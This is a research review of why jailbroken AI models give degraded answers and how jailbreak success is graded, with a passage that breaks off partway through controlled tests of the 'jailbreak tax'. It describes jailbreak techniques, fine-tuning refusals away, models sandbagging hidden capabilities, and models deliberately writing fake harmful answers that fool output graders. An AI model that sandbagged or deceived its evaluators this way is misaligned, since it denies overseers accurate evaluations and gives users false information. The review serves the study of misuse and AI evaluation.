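# Why refusals degrade output quality and how that shapes misuse incentives

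## How a model can answer a forbidden request badly

Companies that build large AI models train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a cyberattack. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer such a request anyway. The answer is often vague, wrong or incoherent, on subjects where the same model may do well in ordinary use. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this loss in *The Jailbreak Tax*. The jailbreak tax is the share of its baseline accuracy that a model loses when it answers under a jailbreak, where the baseline is the same model's accuracy on the same questions with no refusal and no jailbreak.

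The cause of a poor answer matters for misuse. If the wording of the jailbreak spoiled the answer, another wording may produce a good one. If the model lacks the knowledge, no wording will help, and the would-be misuser has to find it elsewhere. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) distinguishes a model's willingness to answer from its capability. A useful answer needs both, but most earlier automated scoring of jailbreaks mainly measured willingness.

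### How knowledge and refusals get into a model

A model learns most of what it knows during pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes a process in which the model works through billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. Whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. If the training text includes virology papers, some virology ends up in the weights, even if nobody meant to teach it.

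Developers can leave prohibited material out of the data at this point, which is called data filtering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence for acting this early: models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training, and developers find that knowledge hard to remove or substantially change afterward.

Safety training, which follows the main training run, teaches a model to refuse or to answer safely. Part of it is fine-tuning, which further trains the finished model on a smaller set of examples, here requests paired with the responses the developer wants. Another part is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and the training makes highly rated kinds of output more likely. Developers also create their own jailbreaks and train the model to refuse them.

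Refusal training isn't aimed at deleting knowledge, so a model that refuses a question about a pathogen may still have the answer in its weights, and a good deal of research suggests it often does. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) discusses this idea as the shallow alignment hypothesis, which holds that some late training changes refusals more readily than broader knowledge and reasoning. The survey finds support for the hypothesis in selected models, but not proof that late training affects only style.

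Many products add a safeguard classifier, a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks prohibited ones. The classifier controls whether an answer reaches the user but doesn't directly affect how good it is. It may affect quality indirectly, because someone who has to get a request past both a classifier and a refusal will tend to disguise it more heavily, and the main model then has to work from the disguised version.

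A misuser faces more of these safeguards with a hosted model than with an open-weight one. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own servers and receives requests over the internet, so it can run classifiers, watch for abuse, close accounts and withdraw a bad version. In 2025, for example, OpenAI rolled back an update to its model GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download, run and alter. OpenAI cannot take back its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, for which Casper and colleagues counted more than 3 million downloads a month. People who run such a model themselves can leave out the classifier and fine-tune the refusals away. Casper and colleagues report that there are thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

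*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so the added risk from them is concentrated among well-resourced actors.

The quality of answers also depends on the kind of access a person has to the model. Users of a hosted model can usually change only the wording of a request, so a jailbreak is their main way past a refusal. Someone with a copy of the weights can change the model instead and ask the question plainly.

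### Five explanations for a poor answer

The simplest explanation is that the jailbreak makes the question harder. Many jailbreaks translate the request, have another model rewrite it, or bury it in unrelated text. The model must then recover the question before answering it, and may lose part of it or drift off the subject. Nikolić and colleagues observed that, on the same model with the same kind of refusal, some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy while others removed most of it. This strongly supports the explanation, because a defect in the model itself ought to show up under every jailbreak.

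Safety training may instead have lowered the ability itself. This is called the alignment tax, a term for which Nikolić and colleagues cite Paul Christiano (2020). (A loss that appears only under a jailbreak is different, despite its similar name.) For models that reason in written steps, *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the tax exactly, calling it the "safety tax". It is J₀ − J₁, or zero if that is negative, where J₀ and J₁ are the model's average scores on harmless reasoning tasks before and after safety training.

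*Safety Tax* (2025) provides evidence that this tax can be real. It gave safety training to models that had already had reasoning training, and found significantly lower reasoning scores across three benchmarks. Training on direct refusals restored more safety than training on the alternative dataset, SafeChain, but reduced accuracy more. The paper called the trade-off seemingly unavoidable, at least for models trained in that order, which now looks too strong. *EvalSafetyGap* reports that the effect depends on the training method and the test, and advises against assuming an unavoidable loss, while *SAVeR$^2$* proposes a training method meant to improve safety without one. Nikolić and colleagues argue that the alignment tax was small at most in their experiments, since their best jailbreaks restored nearly all of the baseline accuracy. But most of the refusals they studied were thin ones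 they had added themselves, so this is weaker evidence about heavy commercial safety training.

A model may also appear to comply but give a worse answer than it could. This is close to sandbagging, in which a model conceals its true capabilities, a behavior that researchers mostly worry about in safety tests. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* found that some leading models respond to harmful requests with text that sounds harmful but is subtly wrong or useless. The tendency varied unpredictably, even between models of one family, and the researchers found no apparent cause. More capable models were better at it. The false answers fooled every monitor in the study that judged only the output, but simple detectors that read the model's internal activity could identify them. These poor answers were an accident of training, but a developer might want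 them. *Training with Honeypots* examines whether models can learn to fail in this safer way when an attack gets through.

The model may also lack the knowledge because the developer filtered it out of the training data or tried to remove it later through unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer shows particular knowledge. Developers hope that either method leaves no such knowledge for a jailbreak to elicit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes unlearning more cautiously, as training meant to "actively suppress" harmful capabilities, and how far unlearning goes beyond suppression is one of the main disputes in the field.

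The simplest explanation for a bad answer is that the model could never do the task. A confident, fluent but wrong answer about a difficult synthesis may only mean that the model is bad at chemistry. Jailbreak studies that use truly dangerous questions can easily miss this because they often have no baseline. Souly and colleagues mention a test set that asked for classified information about nuclear weapons, which was presumably in no model's training data, so a bad answer there would have nothing to do with refusals.

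### What each explanation predicts

Three experiments help to tell these apart. The first is to remove the refusal directly, by fine-tuning it away or using a version of the model that never had it, and then ask the question in plain words. The second is to apply the same jailbreak to a harmless question that the model would have answered anyway. Souly and colleagues did this with general-knowledge exam questions, and also tried their jailbreaks on a model already trained not to refuse. In both experiments the model was already willing to answer, so any change in the answers had to come from the jailbreak's effect on ability. The third is to retrain the model briefly on a few correct answers of the kind it fails to give.

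| Explanation | Lifting the refusal directly | Same jailbreak on a harmless question | Brief retraining on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jailbreak garbles or burdens the request | Accuracy returns to the baseline | Accuracy falls there too | Little to recover once the question is in plain words |
| Alignment tax | Accuracy stays below its level before safety training | Accuracy is already lower without the jailbreak, which takes off nothing more | Quick recovery if safety training masked the ability, slow if it damaged it |
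| The model holds back or misleads | Accuracy may stay low | No change | Sharp rise after one or a few examples |
| Filtering or unlearning took the knowledge away | Accuracy stays low | No change | Slow recovery after filtering, often quick after unlearning |
| The model never had the ability | Accuracy stays low, and so is the baseline | No change | No quick rise; the model has to learn the task |

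These predictions describe pure cases, but real cases combine them. Suppose a jailbreak lowers accuracy by 10 points on harmless questions and by 40 on forbidden ones. The burden of the jailbreak explains roughly 10 of those 40 points, and the other 30 need another explanation. Two of the rows also can't be told apart by examining one model, because a model whose developer filtered out a subject behaves like one that never met the subject by chance. The filter's effect can only be measured by comparing the filtered model with an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered data.

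Researchers have studied the retraining test most carefully, because they can build models in which they know an ability is hidden. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration often restored most of it, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations that were often wrong recovered less, however many the researchers used. This is an obstacle on hazardous subjects, where correct answers are hard to get.

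Those were small models by today's standards, but a later experiment on a larger one supports the same conclusion. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team train five models, some of them to underperform on certain tests, and asked another team to identify those models. Training on one correct demonstration of the affected test restored full performance in every sandbagging model. Training the models only to stop refusing did not work, and neither did training on demonstrations from tests where they were not underperforming. The table therefore treats lifting a refusal and brief retraining as separate experiments, because a model that has stopped refusing can still answer badly even when it has the ability to answer well.

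However, improvement after retraining does not prove that anything was hidden. In the same study, honest models sometimes improved too, and the searching team classified only two of the five models correctly even when it could retrain them. Greenblatt and colleagues note that with an ordinary model, it is often unclear whether fine-tuning has brought out an ability the model still had or restored one it had lost. The amount of training needed is probably the best guide. One worked example cannot contain a whole field, so if one example is enough to produce good answers across the field, the model must have had most of the knowledge already.

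### Suppression and removal

Suppression means that the ability is still in the model but does not normally show in its output. A sign of suppression is that the ability returns easily, either when someone lifts the refusal directly or after a handful of examples, too few to have taught it. Removal means that the model would have to learn the ability again from outside material. Rewording the request then does nothing, a few examples help little, and performance improves only as fast as new material supplies what is missing.

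Greenblatt and colleagues use a narrower test, under which a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A reasonable prompt cannot supply the capability itself, so it may ask for a translation in the manner of a professional translator but may not include a French–English dictionary. Their definition excludes abilities that only fine-tuning restores, but suppression has to include them because the owner of an open-weight model can fine-tune it.

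In practice, suppressing a capability and removing it differ by degree, according to how much training is needed to recover it. A single demonstration can recover a capability hidden behind a password lock. According to Casper and colleagues, further fine-tuning can undo even the best ordinary safety fine-tuning and unlearning within dozens of steps (updates of the weights). Developers of more resistant methods often report that these withstand thousands of training examples or more, but the best last only several hundred steps when outside teams attack them. Some models trained on filtered data have resisted thousands of steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore describes curating training data as a state-of-the-art method for keeping models benign under modification, but adds that nobody yet knows which capabilities it works for.

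The number of training steps is an imperfect measure of how hard it is to restore an ability. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that it is unclear how much the need for suitable training data would hinder anyone. Replacing a removed ability requires data that contains the missing material, while reviving a suppressed one takes a little computing and almost no knowledge of the subject.

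### Questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge

Every test described so far needs questions with known answers, which is a problem for the subjects that matter most. Few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon would work, and publishing a collection of correct ones would help attackers. Researchers therefore use substitutes. Some train a model to refuse ordinary mathematics questions. For hazardous subjects, the usual choice is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark* to measure hazardous knowledge and to test unlearning.

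WMDP is a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Specialists based the questions on threat models of possible attacks, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions avoid the most dangerous facts and cover their precursors, components and related topics instead, because a model that lacks this knowledge probably lacks the most dangerous knowledge too. The writers also removed sensitive and export-controlled information. The set cost over $200,000 to make. Li and colleagues report 4,157 questions, but *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) describes a version with 3,668, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

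A model with no relevant knowledge would score about 25% by guessing. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, while one with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. The inference from a low score assumes that the model is answering as well as it can. Refusals, sandbagging and shallow unlearning can all produce a low score while the knowledge remains in the weights.

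## Grading the answers that jailbroken models give

Most jailbreak studies ask a model prohibited questions and score its answers. The scorer may be a person, a program that looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry", or a second language model that follows written instructions, often called a judge. The studies usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of questions for which at least one answer counted as a success. This method has an advantage over substitute questions because it uses requests close to the ones a misuser would make. But its results depend on the quality of the scorer, which was poor in the early studies.

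### StrongREJECT

In 2024, Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a claim that translating requests into a little-used language defeated GPT-4's refusals 43% of the time. The original paper had printed the start of one answer, which looked like instructions for a bomb, but the full responses contained nothing anyone could act on.

StrongREJECT is a set of 313 forbidden prompts with an automatic grader. The prompts cover six kinds of content that all the major providers prohibited at the time, with at least 50 prompts for each. Each question had to be one that the leading models refused, that a moderately capable model could answer, and that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. This last requirement made the answers easy to check and safe to publish, but it also means that the questions require far less than expert knowledge.

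The grader is a language model that reads the question and the answer, reasons in writing, and then gives three ratings, which combine as follows:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The other two terms are ratings of how specific and how convincing the answer is, given on a five-point scale and rescaled to between 0 and 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing answer with no content. An answer rated 0.5 for specificity and 0.75 for convincingness scores 0.625.

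To check the StrongREJECT grader against people, the team paid five labellers to rate answers to 60 of the prompts under 17 jailbreaks, and took the median rating of each answer. Few of the jailbreaks worked on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 2, so the team added Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, to get enough harmful answers. This gave 1,361 labelled answers. Most of the older graders scored them higher than the labellers did. The simplest grader, which counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, was the worst. Its scores were too high by 0.484 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order, with a rank correlation of −0.394 with the human ranking on GPT-3.5 Turbo. A researcher who used it to find the most dangerous jailbreak would probably have picked one of the weaker ones. The StrongREJECT grader was off by 0.012 on average,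 and its rank correlation was 0.846.

Souly and colleagues suspected that the older graders gave scores that were too high because the jailbreaks that overcome refusals also make models less able. They tested this by running 37 jailbreaks on models that were already willing to answer. Dolphin received all 313 forbidden prompts, and GPT-4o received 171 harmless questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They then compared each jailbreak's effect on ability with how often it avoided a refusal on three models with ordinary safety training. The better a jailbreak avoided refusals, the lower Dolphin's scores and GPT-4o's exam results tended to be.

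This is good evidence that some jailbreaks damage answers by themselves, but weaker evidence of a general trade-off. The team measured refusal avoidance by matching phrases, so a jailbreak that reduces a model to gibberish scores high on avoiding refusals and low on ability. That would produce part of the downward trend even without any deeper link between the two. The exam sample also had only 171 questions, so chance alone can move a score by about seven points either way.

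The same paper also contains the best evidence that a large loss of answer quality is avoidable. When the team took the highest-scoring jailbreak for each prompt, the average score was 0.95 on GPT-4o, 0.96 on Llama 3.1 70B and 0.99 on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Only two methods averaged above 0.5 on GPT-4o on their own, but when one method failed, another usually worked. An attacker willing to try dozens of methods would therefore seem to lose almost no answer quality.

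That reading needs some discounting. Picking the best of 37 answers also selects for the grader's mistakes, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. If a grader wrongly passes 1% of useless answers and its errors are independent, it will pass at least one of 37 useless answers for about 31% of prompts. The attacker also has to recognise the good answer among the bad ones. And giving a convincing answer to a question that anyone could research in an hour is easier than answering a hard one correctly. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model loses its ability whenever a jailbreak overcomes its refusal.

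### How many apparent successes hold up

In 2026, several teams graded jailbroken models' answers by stricter standards and found that most were still not very useful.

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined 60 malicious questions with 11 jailbreaks and sent the resulting 660 requests to GPT-4o mini. They discarded every answer that contained a refusal phrase and labelled 330 of the rest by hand. They counted an answer as a success if the model had understood the question and replied completely, clearly and on topic. Their accuracy figures imply that 73 of the 330 answers, or 22%, met this standard. Existing graders disagreed widely about the same answers. One accepted about 305 of them as successes, and two others recognised none of the 73 real successes.

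Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, used 200 requests, five jailbreaks and four models, and had five graduate students decide by majority vote whether each attempt had worked. The success rate ranged from 2% to 22.5% over the 20 pairings of jailbreak and model, with an average of 11%. Phrase matching put the average at 70%. So roughly one in six of the answers without a refusal phrase was a real success, which is not far from Huang and colleagues' 22%. (The true share is probably somewhat higher, because some refusals use wording that phrase matching misses.)

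Souly and colleagues had tested several of that study's graders two years earlier. The table gives each grader's average error against human scores in 2024 and the average success rate measured with it in 2026. The columns use different units, so they only show whether a grader's tendency to score high or low was the same both times.

| Grader | Average error in 2024 (0 to 1 scale) | Success rate it gave in 2026 |
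|---|---|---|
| Human judges | – | 11% |
| Matching refusal phrases | +0.484 | 70% |
| GPT-4 rating how harmful the answer is | +0.208 | 39% |
| Language model rating how far the answer breaks guidelines | +0.152 | 15% |
| HarmBench, a classifier built for the purpose | +0.013 | 36% |
| StrongREJECT | +0.012 | 21% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.161 | 2% |

The HarmBench and StrongREJECT graders agreed closely with people in 2024, but in 2026 HarmBench reported more than three times the jailbreak success rate that human judges found, and StrongREJECT nearly twice. The human standard was probably stricter in 2026, because those judges had to decide whether an attempt had succeeded, while the 2024 labellers could give partial credit. The jailbreaks also differed. A grader that agrees with people on one set of answers may therefore not agree with them on another.

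The same rubric can err in opposite directions. StrongREJECT was too generous in Liu and colleagues' data, but when GPT-4o mini applied it in Huang and colleagues' data, the model found only about a quarter of the real successes. A StrongREJECT score therefore means little unless the study also names the judge model and the cut-off for success.

In an extreme case, Nguyen and colleagues ran eight kinds of jailbreak on three open-weight models and compared three graders. Translating requests into little-used languages succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to phrase matching, 62.7% according to a trained classifier, and 2.7% according to a judge that followed the StrongREJECT instructions. This method scored highest of the eight with two of the graders and lowest with the third. Of the 50 final answers the researchers read from one model, 31 simply translated the request back into English because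 the model had treated the job as a translation exercise.

On jailbreaks that used a fictional scenario, the StrongREJECT judge counted 37.3% of cases as successes and the classifier counted none, so the judge isn't simply the strictest of the three graders. Without human labels for those answers, nobody can tell which grader was wrong.

The reasons for failure are more informative than the success rates. Liu and colleagues sort answers into five groups: refusals, irrelevant answers, unhelpful answers (on topic, but not detailed enough to use), incorrect answers and successes. Their automatic grader classified most failures as unhelpful. The jailbreaks that disguised requests most heavily produced fewer refusals but more irrelevant and unhelpful answers. Sometimes the disguise changed the question, so that a request about stealing sensitive information became one about ordinary theft. Huang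 and colleagues saw the same change in meaning, and suggest that it explains why some jailbreaks score much lower under their grader than in the papers that introduced them.

This pattern fits the explanation that the jailbreak makes the request harder to answer. A model that had lost the relevant knowledge would presumably give more answers that were detailed and on topic but wrong, and few of the failures were like that. However, wrong answers are also the hardest failures to recognise. The grader compared each answer with a reference answer written by a language model, so the low number of wrong answers may partly reflect errors the grader missed.

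In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026), Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues set out to check whether answers are correct. They classified the requests behind 322 multi-step answers from five jailbreak datasets and found that 94.7% were for a procedure rather than a fact. A procedure fails if one essential step is wrong or the steps are in the wrong order, and ordinary graders check neither. Their grader, SEAV, splits an answer into steps and looks up each one on the web. It then identifies which steps depend on others and checks that each comes after the steps it depends on. Finally, a language model rates from 0 to 1 whether someone could follow the procedure, and any score above 0.25 counts as a success.

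SEAV rejected 26 of 51 multi-step answers that one existing dataset had labelled as successful jailbreaks, 17 of 49 in a second dataset and 15 of 68 in a third, mostly because of false claims or faulty procedures. It accepted all 77 in a fourth dataset, which has more careful labels. These figures measure disagreement between SEAV and the original labels, and no expert determined which was correct.

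A separate test on 137 harmless how-to guides measured how sensitive graders are to the order of steps. The researchers shuffled each guide so that at least one step came before something it depended on. StrongREJECT changed its verdict on only 1.5% of the guides it had accepted in their original order, while SEAV changed its verdict on 61.0%. A plain language-model judge changed its verdict more often than SEAV, but it also changed 26.6% of its verdicts when the new order was valid, so part of its apparent sensitivity was noise.

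SEAV still passes some answers that would be of little use. In a follow-up check, Wu and colleagues found that only 60.3% of the relevant answers in their test data had enough detail, such as quantities or named materials, to follow in practice. Instructions as vague as "tighten until secure" could pass. For this reason, their figures for real successes are more likely to be too high than too low.

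### Answers that are wrong on purpose

In all the studies so far, the bad answers were presumably accidental. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* deals with bad answers that models produce deliberately, which are much harder to grade.

The study took its questions from *ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), a set limited to unambiguous harm, such as building chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The instructions told each of more than 80 models that it could not be honest, helpful and harmless at once on the next question, and would have to give up one of the three. Giving up helpfulness meant refusing, giving up harmlessness meant really answering, and giving up honesty meant writing something that looked like a harmful answer but would not work. Each model reasoned in writing, named its choice and then responded.

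Many leading models chose to give up honesty. Grok 3 hardly ever did so, while Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 did so often. The researchers found that the pattern wasn't explained by the type of post-training, whether the model reasons before answering, or a general tendency to lie. More capable models weren't clearly more inclined to deceive, either. The correlation between capability and choosing to give up honesty was 0.21 across 41 models, which could easily be due to chance.

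The experiment's instructions described the dishonest option, gave an example of it and forced a choice, so the results show which of the offered options a model picks. They are weak evidence of how often a model in ordinary use fakes an answer without being given that option. That rate matters more for misuse, and it is still poorly known.

To test graders, the researchers told models to write answers that looked harmful but contained deliberate flaws. They removed the refusals and gave the rest to eight widely used graders, including HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The flawed answers fooled all eight, and more often when they came from more capable models. Giving StrongREJECT a newer judge, GPT-5 mini, did not solve the problem. Llama Guard, Meta's safeguard classifier, seemed to do best, but only because it also misses a lot of real harm.

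Jailbreak scores therefore become harder to interpret as models improve, because a rising score could mean more real harmful answers or just better fakes.

Wu and colleagues compared six graders on 154 answers from the same study, all from cases where the model had chosen dishonesty. The answers were supposed to be false, but nobody checked each one separately, so a few may have been accidentally right. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge throughout, StrongREJECT passed 95.5% of them as successful jailbreaks. A plain judge passed 57.8%, or 57.1% when it could search the web. SEAV passed the fewest, but still 42.2%. Its figure fell to 18.2% with a different judge model and search service, so the result depends heavily on the model doing the judging.

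Despite its poor result, StrongREJECT graded answers accurately when they had not been selected for deception. On 262 such answers with clear human labels, it agreed with the labels 92.0% of the time, slightly more than SEAV. It rates whether an answer is specific and convincing, so a skilled fake can score well.

The detector that did catch the fakes was a probe, a simple statistical classifier of the model's internal activity. The researchers trained it on pairs of statements about the same facts, one made under instructions to be honest and the other under instructions to be dishonest. On three open-weight models of about 32 billion parameters, it flagged more than 99% of the fake harmful answers and wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of answers to ordinary requests.

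The probe's high detection rate might come from reacting to the harmful subject rather than to the deception. To test this, the team gave mathematics problems harmful themes without changing the mathematics, so they knew whether each answer was right. The probe separated correct answers from deliberately wrong ones reasonably well in the larger models, but not in small ones. When the researchers pushed the model's internal activity along the direction the probe had learned, they could move the share of deliberately wrong answers between 5% and 96%. The probe had therefore probably found something that helped produce the false answers, rather than something that only accompanied them.

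A monitor that read the model's written reasoning did about as well as the probe, because models often write down that they are going to deceive. Both methods need access that outsiders usually lack. A developer can inspect its own model's internal activity, but an independent tester of a hosted model generally sees only the answers, and judging those did not work.

Detectors like these may not work on every kind of false answer. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to report whether they had lied in a conversation. They measured how often the detector scored a random lie higher than a random true statement, where guessing gives 0.5. Training raised this from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie the detector had trained on, but it reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. Detectors trained on other lies were almost unable to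 catch sandbagging, the kind of lie closest to a deliberately bad answer.

These detectors were not activity probes, so the result does not contradict the probe study. The probe succeeded on answers from models told to write fakes, and on one model that the researchers had fine-tuned to do so unprompted, whereas Hopkins and colleagues collected many kinds of lies. They also found that lies were hard to define, since a model that contradicts itself under pressure may simply be confused. About a quarter of their labels changed when a stronger model reviewed the cases with full information.

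### Answers that are openly incomplete

A developer can also limit what its model gives away by having it answer in part and say what it is leaving out. OpenAI adopted this approach for GPT-5, and *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. Yuan and colleagues object that ordinary refusal training depends on guessing what the user intends. They show OpenAI's earlier model o3 answering a technical question about pyrotechnics in full, then refusing a more suspiciously worded request for the same information.

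Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests something else. Reinforcement learning then rewards each response with

r = h × s

where s is a safety score from 0 (a serious violation of policy) to 1 (no violation), and h is a helpfulness score from 0 to 1. A response can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. Suppose a fully detailed answer to a borderline question would get h = 1 and s = 0.2, a bare refusal h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a general overview h = 0.6 and s = 1. Their rewards are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the overview. OpenAI's policy gives the example of a question about how car thieves work, which the model may answer with a broad account of well-known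 methods.

The reward also gives a model little reason to fake a harmful answer. A grader that mistook the fake for a real harmful answer would score it near 0 for safety, and a grader that detected the fake would score it low for helpfulness. The reward does less to discourage an answer that leaves something out without saying so, although the helpfulness score also covers how transparent a refusal is.

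Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training by comparing two pairs of models. They trained the first pair to differ only in the type of safety training. The second pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, differ in many other respects too. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each. In the first pair, safe-completion training made answers safer when the user's purpose was unclear and left safety about the same on openly malicious prompts. The answers judged safe also became more helpful. For malicious prompts, they gained more than one point on a four-point helpfulness scale that gives a bare refusal the lowest score.

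The results on severity are the most relevant to misuse. The researchers rated how much harm the policy-breaking answers to 620 prompts about biological risk could do. For o3, 42.7% of these unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk, compared with 14.7% for the newer GPT-5 Thinking. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy also judged GPT-5 Thinking safer. On 2,000 prompts, they rated half as many of its answers clearly unsafe as o3's, and in the controlled pair the reduction was a third.

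These results call for caution, partly because OpenAI evaluated its own method, mostly with its own models as graders. The large difference on biological prompts comes from the comparison in which the method was not the only change. In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model did slightly worse than its counterpart on malicious prompts about illegal acts, though its extra failures seem to have been mild. The prompts also came from ordinary use, so the paper does not establish how such a model behaves under a determined jailbreak.

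If the effect carries over to jailbreaks, it will make them harder to measure. A jailbreak might stop GPT-5 from refusing without stopping it from leaving out operational detail. A grader would mark the answer as unhelpful, and a researcher might attribute this to the jailbreak tax, when the cause was suppression that a more effective jailbreak or some fine-tuning might undo.

A deceptive answer probably protects against misuse better than an openly partial one, as long as the deception lasts. Someone who receives a general overview knows that details are missing and can look elsewhere, while someone who receives a confident fake may spend time and money on it before finding out. Fakes also mislead automated attacks, which keep adjusting a prompt until a grader reports success. In one experiment in *Strategic Dishonesty*, the researchers instructed a model to act as a decoy, and the attack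 settled on prompts whose answers HarmBench rated as harmful. The probe classified 96% of those answers as fake.

The harms of deception are harder to contain. Models misjudge intent, as the pyrotechnics example shows, and a legitimate chemist or security engineer whose intent was misjudged would get subtly false information with no warning, whereas a refusal or partial answer would only be annoying. The researchers also worry that a habit of lying about dangerous subjects could spread to other subjects. Deception has already made evaluation less reliable. If the standard graders cannot distinguish fake answers from real ones, a developer may believe that a model is leaking dangerous knowledge when it isn't, or dismiss a real leak as fake. On balance, openly partial answers look like the better policy, at least until developers can show that deception stays limited to the cases they intend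 and that they can detect it reliably.

### Missing expertise and missing baselines

Better graders will not solve every problem with this design, because someone still has to know what a correct answer looks like. The human standards in these studies mostly avoid that issue. StrongREJECT's labellers rated how fully a jailbreak had worked, and a layperson could research its prompts. Huang and colleagues required answers to be complete, clear and on topic. A false answer can meet that standard, so their 22% is better read as an upper limit on the share of correct answers. Liu and colleagues did ask whether answers were correct, but their judges were five graduate students, not specialists in each subject.

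*Strategic Dishonesty* found that weaker language models and people without the relevant training could not tell whether a chemical procedure would work. Searching the web helps only when the answer is online. Graders are therefore least reliable on the specialised subjects where a correct answer would do the most harm. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that better grading also carries a risk, because attackers can use the same tools as defenders to identify which jailbroken answers would work.

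Even a panel of experts would need a baseline to compare the answer with. Suppose they agree that GPT-4o mini's answer to a question about a toxin deserves 0.3 out of 1. If the same model would have scored 0.9 with no refusal in the way, the jailbreak has cut its performance by two thirds. But the model may just be bad at toxicology and would have scored 0.3 anyway. A researcher can seldom find out which is true, because a hosted model with its refusals intact won't answer the plain question. To measure the jailbreak tax properly, researchers need questions with known answers that the model would answer freely if nobody had trained it to refuse.

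## Controlled tests on questions with known answers

Nikolić and colleagues obtained the missing baseline by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They then asked the original model the questions directly, asked the refusing model the same questions under a jailbreak, and marked both sets of answers against the same key, so nobody had to judge whether an answer looked useful.

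### Making a model refuse arithmetic

The questions came from three sets. A thousand were biosecurity questions from WMDP, which mainly test recall. Another thousand were from GSM8K, grade-school word problems that take a few steps of reasoning. The rest were from MATH, competition problems in five levels of difficulty. The team tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 in three sizes (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small hosted model from Anthropic. All four models date from 2024.

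The team induced refusals in three ways. The simplest was a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's messages, that told the model not to answer questions on the subject. This doesn't change the model's weights, and it worked unevenly. The 70-billion-parameter Llama refused 99.6% of the mathematics questions, but the smallest Llama refused only 69.5% and the largest 78.3%.

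Fine-tuning produced more consistent refusals. The team trained the two smaller Llama models on 8,000 to 10,000 examples that paired questions on the forbidden subject with refusals worded in different ways. Both models then refused about 95% of the mathematics questions.

Neither method is much like a company's own safety training, so for Claude 3.5 Haiku the team relied on the model's existing refusals. They used GPT-4o to rewrite GSM8K problems around subjects such as bombs or drug trafficking, keeping the numbers and logic the same. Claude refused 92.8% of these questions, which the team named EvilMath.

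Rewriting a problem can also introduce mistakes or make it so strange that a model fails for reasons unrelated to refusals. The team therefore made another version of each EvilMath problem, called UnicornMath, with unusual but innocent content such as unicorns and magic potions. They kept an EvilMath question only if the model had solved its UnicornMath counterpart, so that errors caused by the rewriting would not be blamed on jailbreaks. This precaution seems to have been necessary, since Llama 3.1 405B solved 95.1% of the original GSM8K problems but only 52.0% of UnicornMath, and Claude 3.5 Haiku solved 56.5% of UnicornMath. These figures presumably describe the set before filtering, since scores afterwards should be close to 100%.

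### The formula

As a formula, the jailbreak tax is:

tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy among answered questions) / baseline accuracy

For the Llama models, the baseline is the original model's accuracy before anyone made it refuse. For Claude, it is the accuracy on UnicornMath. Llama 3.1 70B had a baseline of 93.9% on GSM8K. A jailbreak with a tax of 91% would leave the model with 9% of that accuracy, so it would solve about 8.5% of the problems (0.09 × 93.9%).

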